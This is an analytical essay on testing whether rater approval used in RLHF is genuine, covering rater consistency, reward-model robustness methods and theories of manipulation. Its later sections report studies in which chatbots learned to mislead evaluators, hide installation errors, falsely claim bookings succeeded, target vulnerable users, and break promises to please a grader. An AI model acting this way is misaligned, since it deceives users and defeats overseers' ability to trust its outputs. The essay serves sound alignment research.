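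A rater's memory can make framing appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a rater approves both versions of an answer 80% of the time, so tone has no effect, and two independent judgments disagree 32% of the time. If the rater recognises one in five exact repeats and copies the earlier mark, disagreement between exact repeats falls to about 26%. If the rater doesn't recognise the altered versions, disagreement between differently framed versions stays at 32%. The resulting gap of about 6 points is larger than the 4-point gap that a real 20-point shift in approval would produce. If the rater also recognises the altered versions and copies the earlier marks, memory can hide a real effect.

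Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats, and separate sessions where possible. Twenty items look too few, given that people in the survey remembered answers after 127 questions. But memory may be weaker for long chatbot answers, since people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment often failed to notice when the software showed them the answer they had rejected.

Repeating items on separate days is safer, but a longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed research on repeated labelling of texts and found two studies that compared different gaps. In both, people were less consistent after longer gaps. The tester should therefore leave the same gap between exact repeats as between altered versions, and randomise their order. If every confident answer came on Monday and every hedged one on Thursday, a bad mood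 on Thursday would look like a framing effect.

### Responses without a preference behind them

Random error can occur because a rater cares about an answer but is torn, or because the rater has no view of it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with their own answers at other times. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no real opinion.

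Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to AI training. They distinguish four types of response and suggest how to handle each.

| Type of response | What happens | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve how the question is asked and interpret the response with caution |
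| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real preference, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

In their scheme, low consistency on exact repeats suggests a non-attitude, and low consistency across equivalent wordings suggests a constructed preference. They accept that varying answers can still be informative. A rater who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

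To find exact repeats, they used *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the answers on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. They started with 136 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and model were the same. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

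One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people no basis for a preference. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

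The 57% is a share of cases the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the answer's topic. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes, as we would expect if the researchers assumed that nobody can have a real preference about a greeting.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases were repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues report that people rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, then two answers from the same model at each later turn. Those two answers can be identical. Some of the 44 prompts, such as a thank-you for "very helpful advice", read like mid-conversation replies that a person is unlikely to have typed twice, so the rater may have seen the identical answers side by side. If the repeats did come from different turns,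 the rival answers may have differed, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower mark next to a better one.

### Similar prompts without repeats

To study changes of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used harmfulness ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven pairs of prompts similar enough to use. They judged three pairs equivalent and expected one prompt in each of the other four to be rated more harmful.

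Raters scored the two prompts in an equivalent pair more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was milder than the other, and 7.9% of responses rated the milder one more than 15 points worse.

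Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the 16.7% has no baseline. If people would also have given marks more than 30 points apart to an exact repeat 16.7% of the time, framing would explain none of it. The average marks suggest that a shared framing effect is absent from two of the three pairs:

| Equivalent pair | Average marks | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
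| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the app pair, the large individual differences could be random error or opposite reactions to the wording that cancel out, and only repeated measurements could show which. The reactor pair has a shift of about 15 points, but its prompts may not be equivalent. Overriding controls and ignoring alarms suggests sabotage, while increasing a reactor's power could sound like a reckless but ordinary goal. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher judged the pairs and that other people might disagree.

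The share of large differences also depends on where the marks fall on the scale. Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, and two marks close to 0 can't be 30 points apart. Without that pair, the share rises from 16.7% to 23%.

Their supplementary survey doesn't settle the question either. It had 15 participants and two such pairs, so the 13% who gave inconsistent marks were two people.

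### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To identify these raters, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of prompts that person had rated. They then simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

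The appendix to their study gives a lower figure. When the panels included only the more consistent half of raters, verdicts flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). They flipped on another 11 when the panels included only the less consistent half. The two sets total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the main figure may count both.

A larger problem is that careful raters can score as inconsistent on this measure, because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous and their marks should vary accordingly. A rater who ignored everything except the topic, giving every prompt about child harm 95 and every prompt about privacy 40, would score as perfectly consistent. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the raters who respond best to differences that matter.

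The more consistent raters also gave marks about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to leniency and is not just symmetrical noise. But raters near the top of the scale have less room to vary, and dividing by each rater's own variation corrects for only part of this. For example, a strict rater may still score as consistent on child harm by giving every prompt on that theme between 90 and 100 while using more of the scale for milder topics. Comparing exact repeats among raters with similar average marks would be a fairer test.

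The size of the effect is also specific to this dataset. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a small change in the panel can flip a verdict that was close to 50.

### Disagreement between raters and error within them

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls it "variation" instead, because two different labels can both be reasonable. Having raters judge the same answer more than once helps separate real differences of opinion from error. If two raters approve an answer with probabilities p and q, the rate at which they disagree with each other exceeds the average rate at which they disagree with themselves by (p − q)².

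In *Consistency is Key*, sixteen people labelled 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and labelled them again two weeks later. They disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time. Under an extended version of the identity that covers tasks with more than two labels, only the difference of 7.5 points comes from stable differences between people. More than three quarters of the disagreement between raters would have occurred even if they had all held the same views and been just as inconsistent. This share could be smaller elsewhere, because the texts were ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and some people may have changed their minds in two weeks.

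The two rates don't explain why people disagree. *Consistency is Key* proposed that when raters disagree with each other but are consistent in their own answers, this suggests the question is subjective, and when they are also inconsistent in their own answers, it suggests the question is ambiguous or difficult. But two experts' labels of the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward did not match this pattern, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

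*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes a rater's errors from the effect of having to choose one option when several seem acceptable. Suppose a rater sees the confident and hedged 4-gram answers side by side, thinks they are equally good, and has to pick one. The rater may choose at random each time, and so contradict their earlier choice half the time. By Ghafouri and colleagues' criterion, that looks like a non-attitude, but the invariance half of the test requires indifference between these two answers. Pairs in which one dose is wrong can distinguish this rater from one who doesn't care about any of the answers, because a rater who cares about accuracy should choose the right dose consistently.

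## What happens when a model is trained on approval that has been checked?

A test shows how raters or a reward model respond to existing answers, but training changes the answers. A chatbot that learns from approval produces more of whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that no one tested. Approval can therefore pass both halves of the test before training and still reward the wrong things by the end.

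### Teaching a reward model both halves

The most direct use of the test is to turn it into training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, from Google DeepMind, does this with a method called Crome. It starts from about 60,000 ordinary comparisons and adds new ones in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance.
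2. For sensitivity, the same model rewrites answers one attribute at a time. An upgraded copy of a rejected answer counts as better than the original, and a degraded copy of a preferred answer counts as worse.
3. For invariance, Crome takes two answers to the same question, sets them against an unrelated question, and labels them a tie.
4. It drops new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles correctly. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

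In the painkiller example, a degraded copy would give 8 grams instead of 4. For a tie, Crome could set a confident answer and a hedged one against a question about unblocking a sink. Neither answer helps with the sink, so the reward model has no good reason to prefer one, and the label discourages it from falling back on tone. If d is the gap between the two scores, the training penalty for a tie is

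½ log(1 + exp(d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−d))

which is smallest when the gap is zero.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each of three reward models, all based on Gemma-2-9B, got right. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data. RewardBench is a standard set of comparisons, and reWordBench alters them in ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation.

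| Reward model | Comparisons like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome did better on both benchmarks, although it was not trained on reWordBench's alterations, and slightly worse on comparisons like its training data. We would expect this if those comparisons partly reward framing, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

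These figures come from reward models that read two answers together and pick one. When the models scored each answer separately, as RLHF usually requires, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0. Crome's gain in invariance also looks smaller after accounting for its higher accuracy on the unaltered answers, which seems to explain much of its advantage on reWordBench. By the developers' measure, the alterations cut Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%.

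One reason may be that the ties cover only answers that are useless for the question. A reward model could learn to ignore style in those cases and still reward it everywhere else. The developers come close to conceding this when they write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A fully invariant model would reward bullet points only when they help the reader.

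They also created ties more directly, by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in substance while keeping the worse answer's style. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The direct method depends more on the rewriter, which may fail to match the substance or may make the unrequested changes that RATE tries to cancel out.

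Crome assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and the relevant attributes. In practice, an attribute counts as relevant if it is on Gemini's list. If the list leaves out kindness towards a frightened user, no upgraded or degraded pair will train the reward model to score it higher. The training data also keeps the original comparisons and their labels, so any preference for confident prose in those labels remains.

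### Separating the score from everything else

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model instead of the data. A reward model first represents a question and answer as a long list of numbers. The paper's method, CausalRM, converts that list into two shorter ones, with 128 numbers for scoring and 512 for everything else. The score can depend only on the 128, and a penalty limits how much information they carry. A second predictor is trained to predict the rater's choice from the 512, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. The two lists together must still be enough to reconstruct the original one.

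Yang and colleagues tested sensitivity by swapping only the final answer in solutions to maths problems. They did this 100 times in each direction on each of seven datasets.

| Reward model | Score fell when a right answer became wrong | Score rose when a wrong answer became right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

CausalRM is clearly better, but in about one case in seven its score still moved the wrong way or didn't move at all. The final answer is also the easiest relevant feature to find in a maths solution.

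To test invariance, they planted a bias by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of training comparisons. They then tested the reward models on comparisons where the phrase appeared equally often on both sides. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. CausalRM also beat two methods that were given the feature to ignore, although it was not given that information.

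The reason this works is less clear. If raters like long answers, length helps to predict their choices. The second predictor would then push information about length out of the 512 numbers, so it would have to go into the 128 that determine the score. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the relevant part of an answer under certain conditions, one of which is that the preferences in the data depend only on that part. If raters favour confident prose, confidence counts as relevant by definition. The proof therefore doesn't cover framing effects that most raters share, and evidence that the method works on those has to come from experiments.

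### Right verdicts for other reasons

An accurate reward model may still be responding to something other than correctness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the questions and solutions given to maths reward models. Deleting the question changed the scores less than changing its numbers or cutting steps from the solution. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, its pick was correct 66.5% of the time on average with the question and 66.1% without it. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect whether a solution is internally consistent.

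That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so a human marker could often grade it without the question. Changing the numbers in the question makes a correct solution wrong, so a scorer that is sensitive to the question should give it a lower score. Xu and colleagues measured how far each score moved, but not whether it moved in the right direction.

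The swapped answers are a better test of whether a reward model responds to correctness or only to consistency. Correcting a wrong final answer often makes it contradict the faulty working above it, so a reward model that responded only to consistency would tend to lower the score. The ordinary reward model raised the score 63.7% of the time, which suggests that it responds to correctness, but only weakly.

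Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and developers can train on those reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke experts' written reasons for preferring one answer into separate points and counted how many of them a model also gave. The best of 19 models matched about 40%. In one example, experts preferred an advert because it named the product and kept to 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons, while the smaller o3-mini chose the same advert for its emoji and layout. When a reward model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its match with the experts' reasons declined during training. When it also had to give matching reasons, the match rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two benchmarks was 3 and 7 points higher than with verdicts alone.

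Higher accuracy suggests that this training improved the judgments as well as the explanations. But the match measures what a model writes, and a reason can appear in the text without affecting the verdict. To find out whether the missing product name affected the verdict, a tester would still have to add it to the losing advert and see if the verdict changed.

### How a negligible weight adds up

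Suppose the score of an answer is its quality q plus small amounts for features that should not count:

score = q + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is the amount of a feature in the answer, and each w is the weight the score gives to one unit of that feature. Suppose one feature is the number of empty reassuring sentences, with a weight of 0.05. When a tester adds one such sentence to an answer, the score rises by 0.05. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the reassuring version 51.2% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take about 12,500 comparisons, so the tester treats the feature as negligible.

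A chatbot in training can add 20 such sentences and gain a full point, enough to win 73% of comparisons against an answer of equal quality. The right dose in the earlier painkiller example added only 0.4 points, so a wrong answer with 20 reassurances would outscore a right answer with none. Moving 20 different features by one unit each would also add a full point if each had a weight of 0.05.

Training finds these points without the chatbot planning it, because answers with an extra reassurance score slightly higher than others of similar quality. Real improvements also raise the score, but a chatbot that doesn't know the right dose can always add another reassuring sentence. If the developer then finds the reassurances and stops them from affecting the score, the best remaining gain will come from some other feature.

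Tied pairs like Crome's do little to reduce weights this small. Under Crome's formula, a one-point gap between the two answers' scores raises the penalty for a tie by 0.12, but a gap of 0.05 raises it by only 0.0003.

The straight-line formula is a simplification. Real raters would probably find 20 reassurances absurd and mark the answer down. But a reward model may have been trained on few such answers, so its score could keep rising after human approval started to fall. It could also respond far more strongly to the tenth reassurance than to the first. A tester who adds one sentence learns only how the score behaves near ordinary answers. Testing 20 sentences would reveal this problem, but the tester would first have to suspect the feature and guess how far training will push it.

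### What training has found

Even choosing among existing answers can expose such weaknesses. In one Crome experiment, a language model wrote several replies to each of a set of harmful requests, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often the chosen reply was harmful.

| Reward model | Best of 2 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8% | 42.1% |
| RRM | 32.5% | 41.7% |
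| Crome | 32.2% | 39.4% |

With all three reward models, harmful replies became more common as the number of replies to choose from grew. The increase was slower with Crome, which also had the lowest figures, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents this as a success.

Accuracy on fixed comparisons can also be a poor guide to what happens in training. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with InfoRM, an earlier method that tries to filter out irrelevant information. InfoRM was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model on maths comparisons, at 66.1% against 67.9%. But training a language model on InfoRM's scores cut the share of problems it solved from 66.9% to 48.0%, and InfoRM's scores did not reflect the drop. The model had begun writing truncated solutions that often left out the final answer. Training on CausalRM's scores raised the share to 74.0%, and the predicted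 and true scores rose together.

These examples concern flaws in reward models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can also learn to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. The study used small language models that are now far out of date. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

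Training raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after, and their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The programming result is the most relevant to the test. Evaluators typically checked a program by running two or three simple cases, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest cases in the benchmark. This approval was sensitive only to errors that simple cases reveal. After training, the model made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but it produced programs that passed every case the evaluators tried and were still partly wrong. If a tester had planted only obvious bugs, these evaluators would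 have passed the test for sensitivity to errors.

Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to exploit a weakness that few users share. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

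If encouragement raises approval by 50 points among 2% of users and does nothing for the rest, the average over all raters rises by only one point. A chatbot can still target those users, because a conversation can reveal information about the user. As Williams and colleagues point out, the chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only what works on raters in general.

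Williams and colleagues found that filtering training data could replace one harmful behaviour with another. In their booking task, the software failed and the chatbot had to tell the user. Users disliked hearing this, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter often missed. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the conversations about temptation, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety benchmarks. The study shows that training can produce these behaviours, but because all of the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users reward them.

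A chatbot may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish a coding task.

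| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This experiment resembles the invariance half of the test, applied to the model instead of the rater. Whether the model keeps its word should depend on the developers' wishes, but the late version followed the grader instead. The late version also followed the grader more than the early version did on coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. This held on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the evidence was mixed on some of them.

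The grader here was automatic software, and the evidence comes from a single training run, so extending it to human approval is an inference. If it does carry over, training on well-checked approval would not ensure that a model cares about accuracy. Suppose raters respond only to the dose a chatbot gives, not the tone. A chatbot that gives the right dose because it cares about accuracy would earn the same approval as one that does so because raters check doses. Højmark and colleagues make the general point that training has nothing to penalise in a model that correctly predicts its grader. The two chatbots would behave differently only when the second expects no check or a careless one.

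### Can checking keep up with training?

Keeping the tested features secret and changing them regularly can make the test harder to beat. It stops a developer from correcting only the features on a known list and reporting a pass. It also helps with models that recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues found that a model sometimes took a stated grader preference for a trap and sided with users or developers instead. This is partly why they planted beliefs about the grader's preferences through training documents rather than the prompt.

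Keeping the list secret doesn't stop any feature from affecting the score, though, and training shapes a chatbot by that score whether or not it has seen the list. Suppose a tester draws 50 features at random from a pool of 1,000 and all of them pass. At 95% confidence, more than 50 features in the pool could still fail, and one is enough for training to exploit. The random draw still gives an unbiased estimate of how common failures are, which a fixed list can't do.

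Searching for weaknesses after training makes better use of the tester's time, because the new answers show which features gained approval. If the trained chatbot reassures users far more than before, the tester can make versions of its answers with and without the reassurances, at the length the chatbot now uses. The search also has to cover the right conversations, because standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in Williams and colleagues' chatbots, and showed none where only 2% of users were exploitable. They suggest inspecting outputs from the situations the chatbot trained on. Language models could spot encouragement of drug use there, but often missed subtler steering, such as talking users out of a booking.

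Some weaknesses may be invisible to everyone searching for them. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could not have reported the programs' faults because they had not seen them. The stall in correctness was visible only on the benchmark's full set of about 34 cases per program. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on their own models. A search for weaknesses therefore works best when some tasks have answers that come from a source other than the approving raters.

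Limiting the training addresses the problem more directly. Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, and they can stop training early. If a limit keeps the chatbot to five reassurances, they add only 0.25 points, less than the 0.4 points for the right dose. The limit keeps answers close to those that testers have examined, so the test's results remain relevant. But it also holds back real improvements, and nobody knows in advance where to set it. Williams and colleagues' chatbots picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. Rising reward scores don't help developers choose when to stop, as Wu's reward models with corrupted labels also showed.

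Methods like Crome and CausalRM, which need no list of framing features, can weaken the effect of many such features at once, including some nobody has named. CausalRM's resistance to the planted phrase is good evidence for this. But both methods learn from variation in the answers in their training data. If none of those answers contains 20 reassurances, the reward model can't learn from them how to score an answer that does. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* lists drastically new kinds of misleading feature as an open question for Crome.

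The replies work better together. A developer could train a reward model with ties and degraded answers, limit how far the chatbot changes during training, and then rerun the test on its new answers, concentrating on the features that changed most. Each round would show whether approval still follows quality in the answers the chatbot now gives. This is slower and costs more than a single test before training, and it would still miss a chatbot that behaves well only because it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues also suggest repeating their own measurement during training, because a sudden rise in a model's deference to its grader could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something its developers did not intend.

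## Does passing the test show that approval is genuine?

A rater who passes both halves of the test responds to the features that matter and ignores the framing features that the tester varied. Passing shows only how the rater now responds to what is visible in an output. A rater could pass even though we would hesitate to call their approval genuine, or fail despite having sound judgment.

### The manipulated rater

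Suppose a rater, Nora, has always thought that answers about medicines should warn of serious side effects. A company that sells painkillers secretly designs her training course and plays on her fears until she believes that warnings do more harm than good. She then rates carefully, ignoring tone and marking down answers that give wrong doses or include warnings. Nora passes the test if it uses her own list of what should count, although a medical authority's standard would expose the problem.

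Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a similar danger, in which an AI system persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate persuasion. Klenk argues that designers should not simply revise their theory of manipulation to match what these users now think.

Fischer and Ravizza handle such cases by requiring that the mechanism that produces an action be the agent's own. In their example, Mary has always strongly supported abortion rights, but a surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose abortion. The new preferences respond to reasons, because Mary would support abortion if she recognised a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible for acting on them, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism behind her choices.

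Fischer lists three conditions for taking responsibility. People must see that their choices have effects in the world, accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment, and base this view of themselves appropriately on the evidence. Fischer is willing to drop the second condition, because someone who concludes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves blame may still be responsible. Mary could still make the new mechanism her own, for example by learning about the surgery and accepting its results.

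Philosophers disagree about whether ownership solves the problem. Michael Bratman imagined a similar operation on himself and suggested that the surgeon, though open to moral criticism, might have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza reply that responsibility also depends on how a person came to respond to those reasons. Bratman also asked what distinguishes an implanted mechanism from ordinary deliberation. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of this and rely on intuition, although they concede that intuitions about manipulation can shift with how someone presents a case. This makes it awkward to use those intuitions to decide which approval is free of framing.

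Derk Pereboom raises a different objection. In his first case, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly, and he decides to kill someone. Pereboom then moves in steps to an ordinary murderer in a world where earlier events determine everything people do. He concludes that none of these killers is responsible, because their actions all trace back to conditions beyond their control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses ownership to separate the cases. In his view, Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists intervene directly, but a person can be responsible even if a designer set them up at the start of life to act in a certain way.

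Nora's case is less clear than either of these. Nobody operated on her, and she may have thought about what the course told her. Excluding every rater with a history like hers would exclude a great many people. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences may shape our attitudes without engaging our ability to assess them critically.

Even a perfect account of ownership would not help the test identify Nora. Another rater might have reached the same view of warnings by reading medical research, and the two could give identical marks to every altered version. Identical marks would produce the same reward model, so a chatbot would learn the same thing from either rater. Their different histories would still affect whether a company could fairly say that the chatbot reflects what its raters value.

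### Defects the rater cannot see

A rater may respond to every defect she can see and still approve bad work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software. When an installation fails, the assistant can send the error messages where the user won't see them, so she has to guess from the log what happened. If she thinks a log without errors probably means the installation succeeded, training on her approval teaches the assistant to hide errors.

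In their model, a rater judges an output by its expected value, given what she believes happened:

apparent value = sum over possible events of P(event given what she sees) × value of the event

Suppose the rater values a working installation at 10 points and a failed one at 0, and she thinks that a short log with no errors means success 90% of the time. Reading a long log that proves success takes time she values at half a point.

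| What happened | What she sees | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Error message | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, error hidden | Short log, no errors | 0 | 9 |
| Worked | Short log, no errors | 10 | 9 |
| Worked | Long log proving success | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Hiding the error gains 9 points of apparent value without improving anything. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The table also shows what they call overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a better impression. The long log looks better to the rater, who would be better off with the short one. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, RLHF either finds the best behaviour or produces at least one of these two faults.

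This rater could easily pass the test. Her approval falls if the tester adds an error message to the log and stays the same if the tester changes the log's typeface. To catch the problem, the tester would need a failed installation with a clean log, and would have to know independently that it had failed. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming study had the same weakness.

Her approval is sincere, and her reasoning may be faultless given what she knows. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between real and apparent value would disappear on average if she knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic. The problem already arises in ordinary use, because people who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up often haven't seen the web pages it relied on.

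### A different meaning of "helpful"

Raters can also pass while answering a different question from the one the developer meant. Suppose a developer asks raters which answer is more helpful to a student stuck on a maths problem. The developer means the answer that teaches the student most, but one rater takes "helpful" to mean the answer that finishes the homework. He marks down solutions with mistakes and ignores empty praise, so he passes a test of those two features. But he also consistently prefers a full solution to a good hint.

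His approval responds to reasons and expresses what he thinks, so it seems genuine, but it shouldn't be treated as approval of good teaching. A tester could discover the difference by comparing a full solution with a hint, but would first have to suspect that raters understand the question differently. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values, so their analysis doesn't cover this problem.

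### Sound judgments that fail

A careful rater can fail the test because she relies on a trusted source. Suppose a tester changes the painkiller answer from 4 grams to 8 but leaves in a sentence attributing the figure to the national medicines regulator. A rater who has always found such attributions accurate approves the answer and fails the sensitivity half of the test. She is wrong about the dose, but trusting the regulator was reasonable. Her failure is still a useful warning to the developer, because a chatbot trained on her approval could learn to invent attributions.

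A rater may also be responding to a real signal that the tester has classed as framing. Suppose a rater has found that programs with clear variable names usually contain fewer bugs. The tester replaces the names in a working program with random letters, which doesn't change what the program does, and the rater gives it a lower mark. As with the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe, the original names gave her evidence about the author's care. She doesn't know that the tester has broken the usual link between names and bugs.

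Indifference to tone can also look like a failure. A rater who has to choose between two equally good answers might always pick the more confident one, yet switch to the other if it were even slightly clearer. A reward model trained only on equally good pairs would still learn a strong preference for confidence. The test would correctly predict this, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rater cares about tone.

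### Comparing the test with theories of manipulation

The test examines how people respond to an influence, while theories of manipulation concern what makes an influence manipulative. One common theory is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. If this is right, the test might seem to detect manipulation, since people whose approval shifts when only the tone changes appear to be responding to something other than reasons.

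Bypassing is hard to define, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains. If it means avoiding deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging don't count as manipulation. If it includes every non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview counts, because one day's clothes are weak evidence of what a person is usually like.

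Klenk objects that accepting testimony also bypasses reason, if reason means conscious deliberation. People often believe a credible source without thinking the matter through, and the source has not manipulated them. The same goes for some mental shortcuts, such as choosing the option you recognise, which is rational when recognition tends to go with the quality you want. These examples resemble the cases of the trusted regulator and the clear variable names, so equating genuine approval with conscious reasoning would produce the same false failures as the test.

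Manipulation can also work through a person's reasoning. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful by supplying misleading evidence. Othello might have kept trusting her if the evidence had pointed the other way, so he could pass a test of sensitivity to evidence while Iago manipulates him. Massimo Renzo allows for this by defining manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, often by exploiting their ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons count in such theories, since moral, prudential, objective and subjective reasons can all differ. The test also needs a standard for which reasons are relevant.

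Klenk's alternative is to call influence manipulative when the influencer aims to be effective but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The influencer need not intend to trick anyone. For example, software can compare two versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells more. If the winning page makes it hard to cancel a subscription, Klenk would count it as manipulative even if nobody planned that.

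RLHF resembles this software because it makes wordings that win approval more likely, whether or not they win it by giving reasons. But if raters responded only to good reasons, training on their approval would push a chatbot to give good reasons. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. With such raters, the two outputs might differ little.

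The comparison and the approval test can give different results. If a doctor explains a treatment honestly in a naturally soothing voice, a patient swayed by the voice would fail the invariance half of the test, even though the doctor hasn't manipulated anyone. In the opposite case, Othello responds to evidence but is still being manipulated. Klenk's criterion also needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves, and Klenk acknowledges a risk that it would class all generative AI as manipulative.

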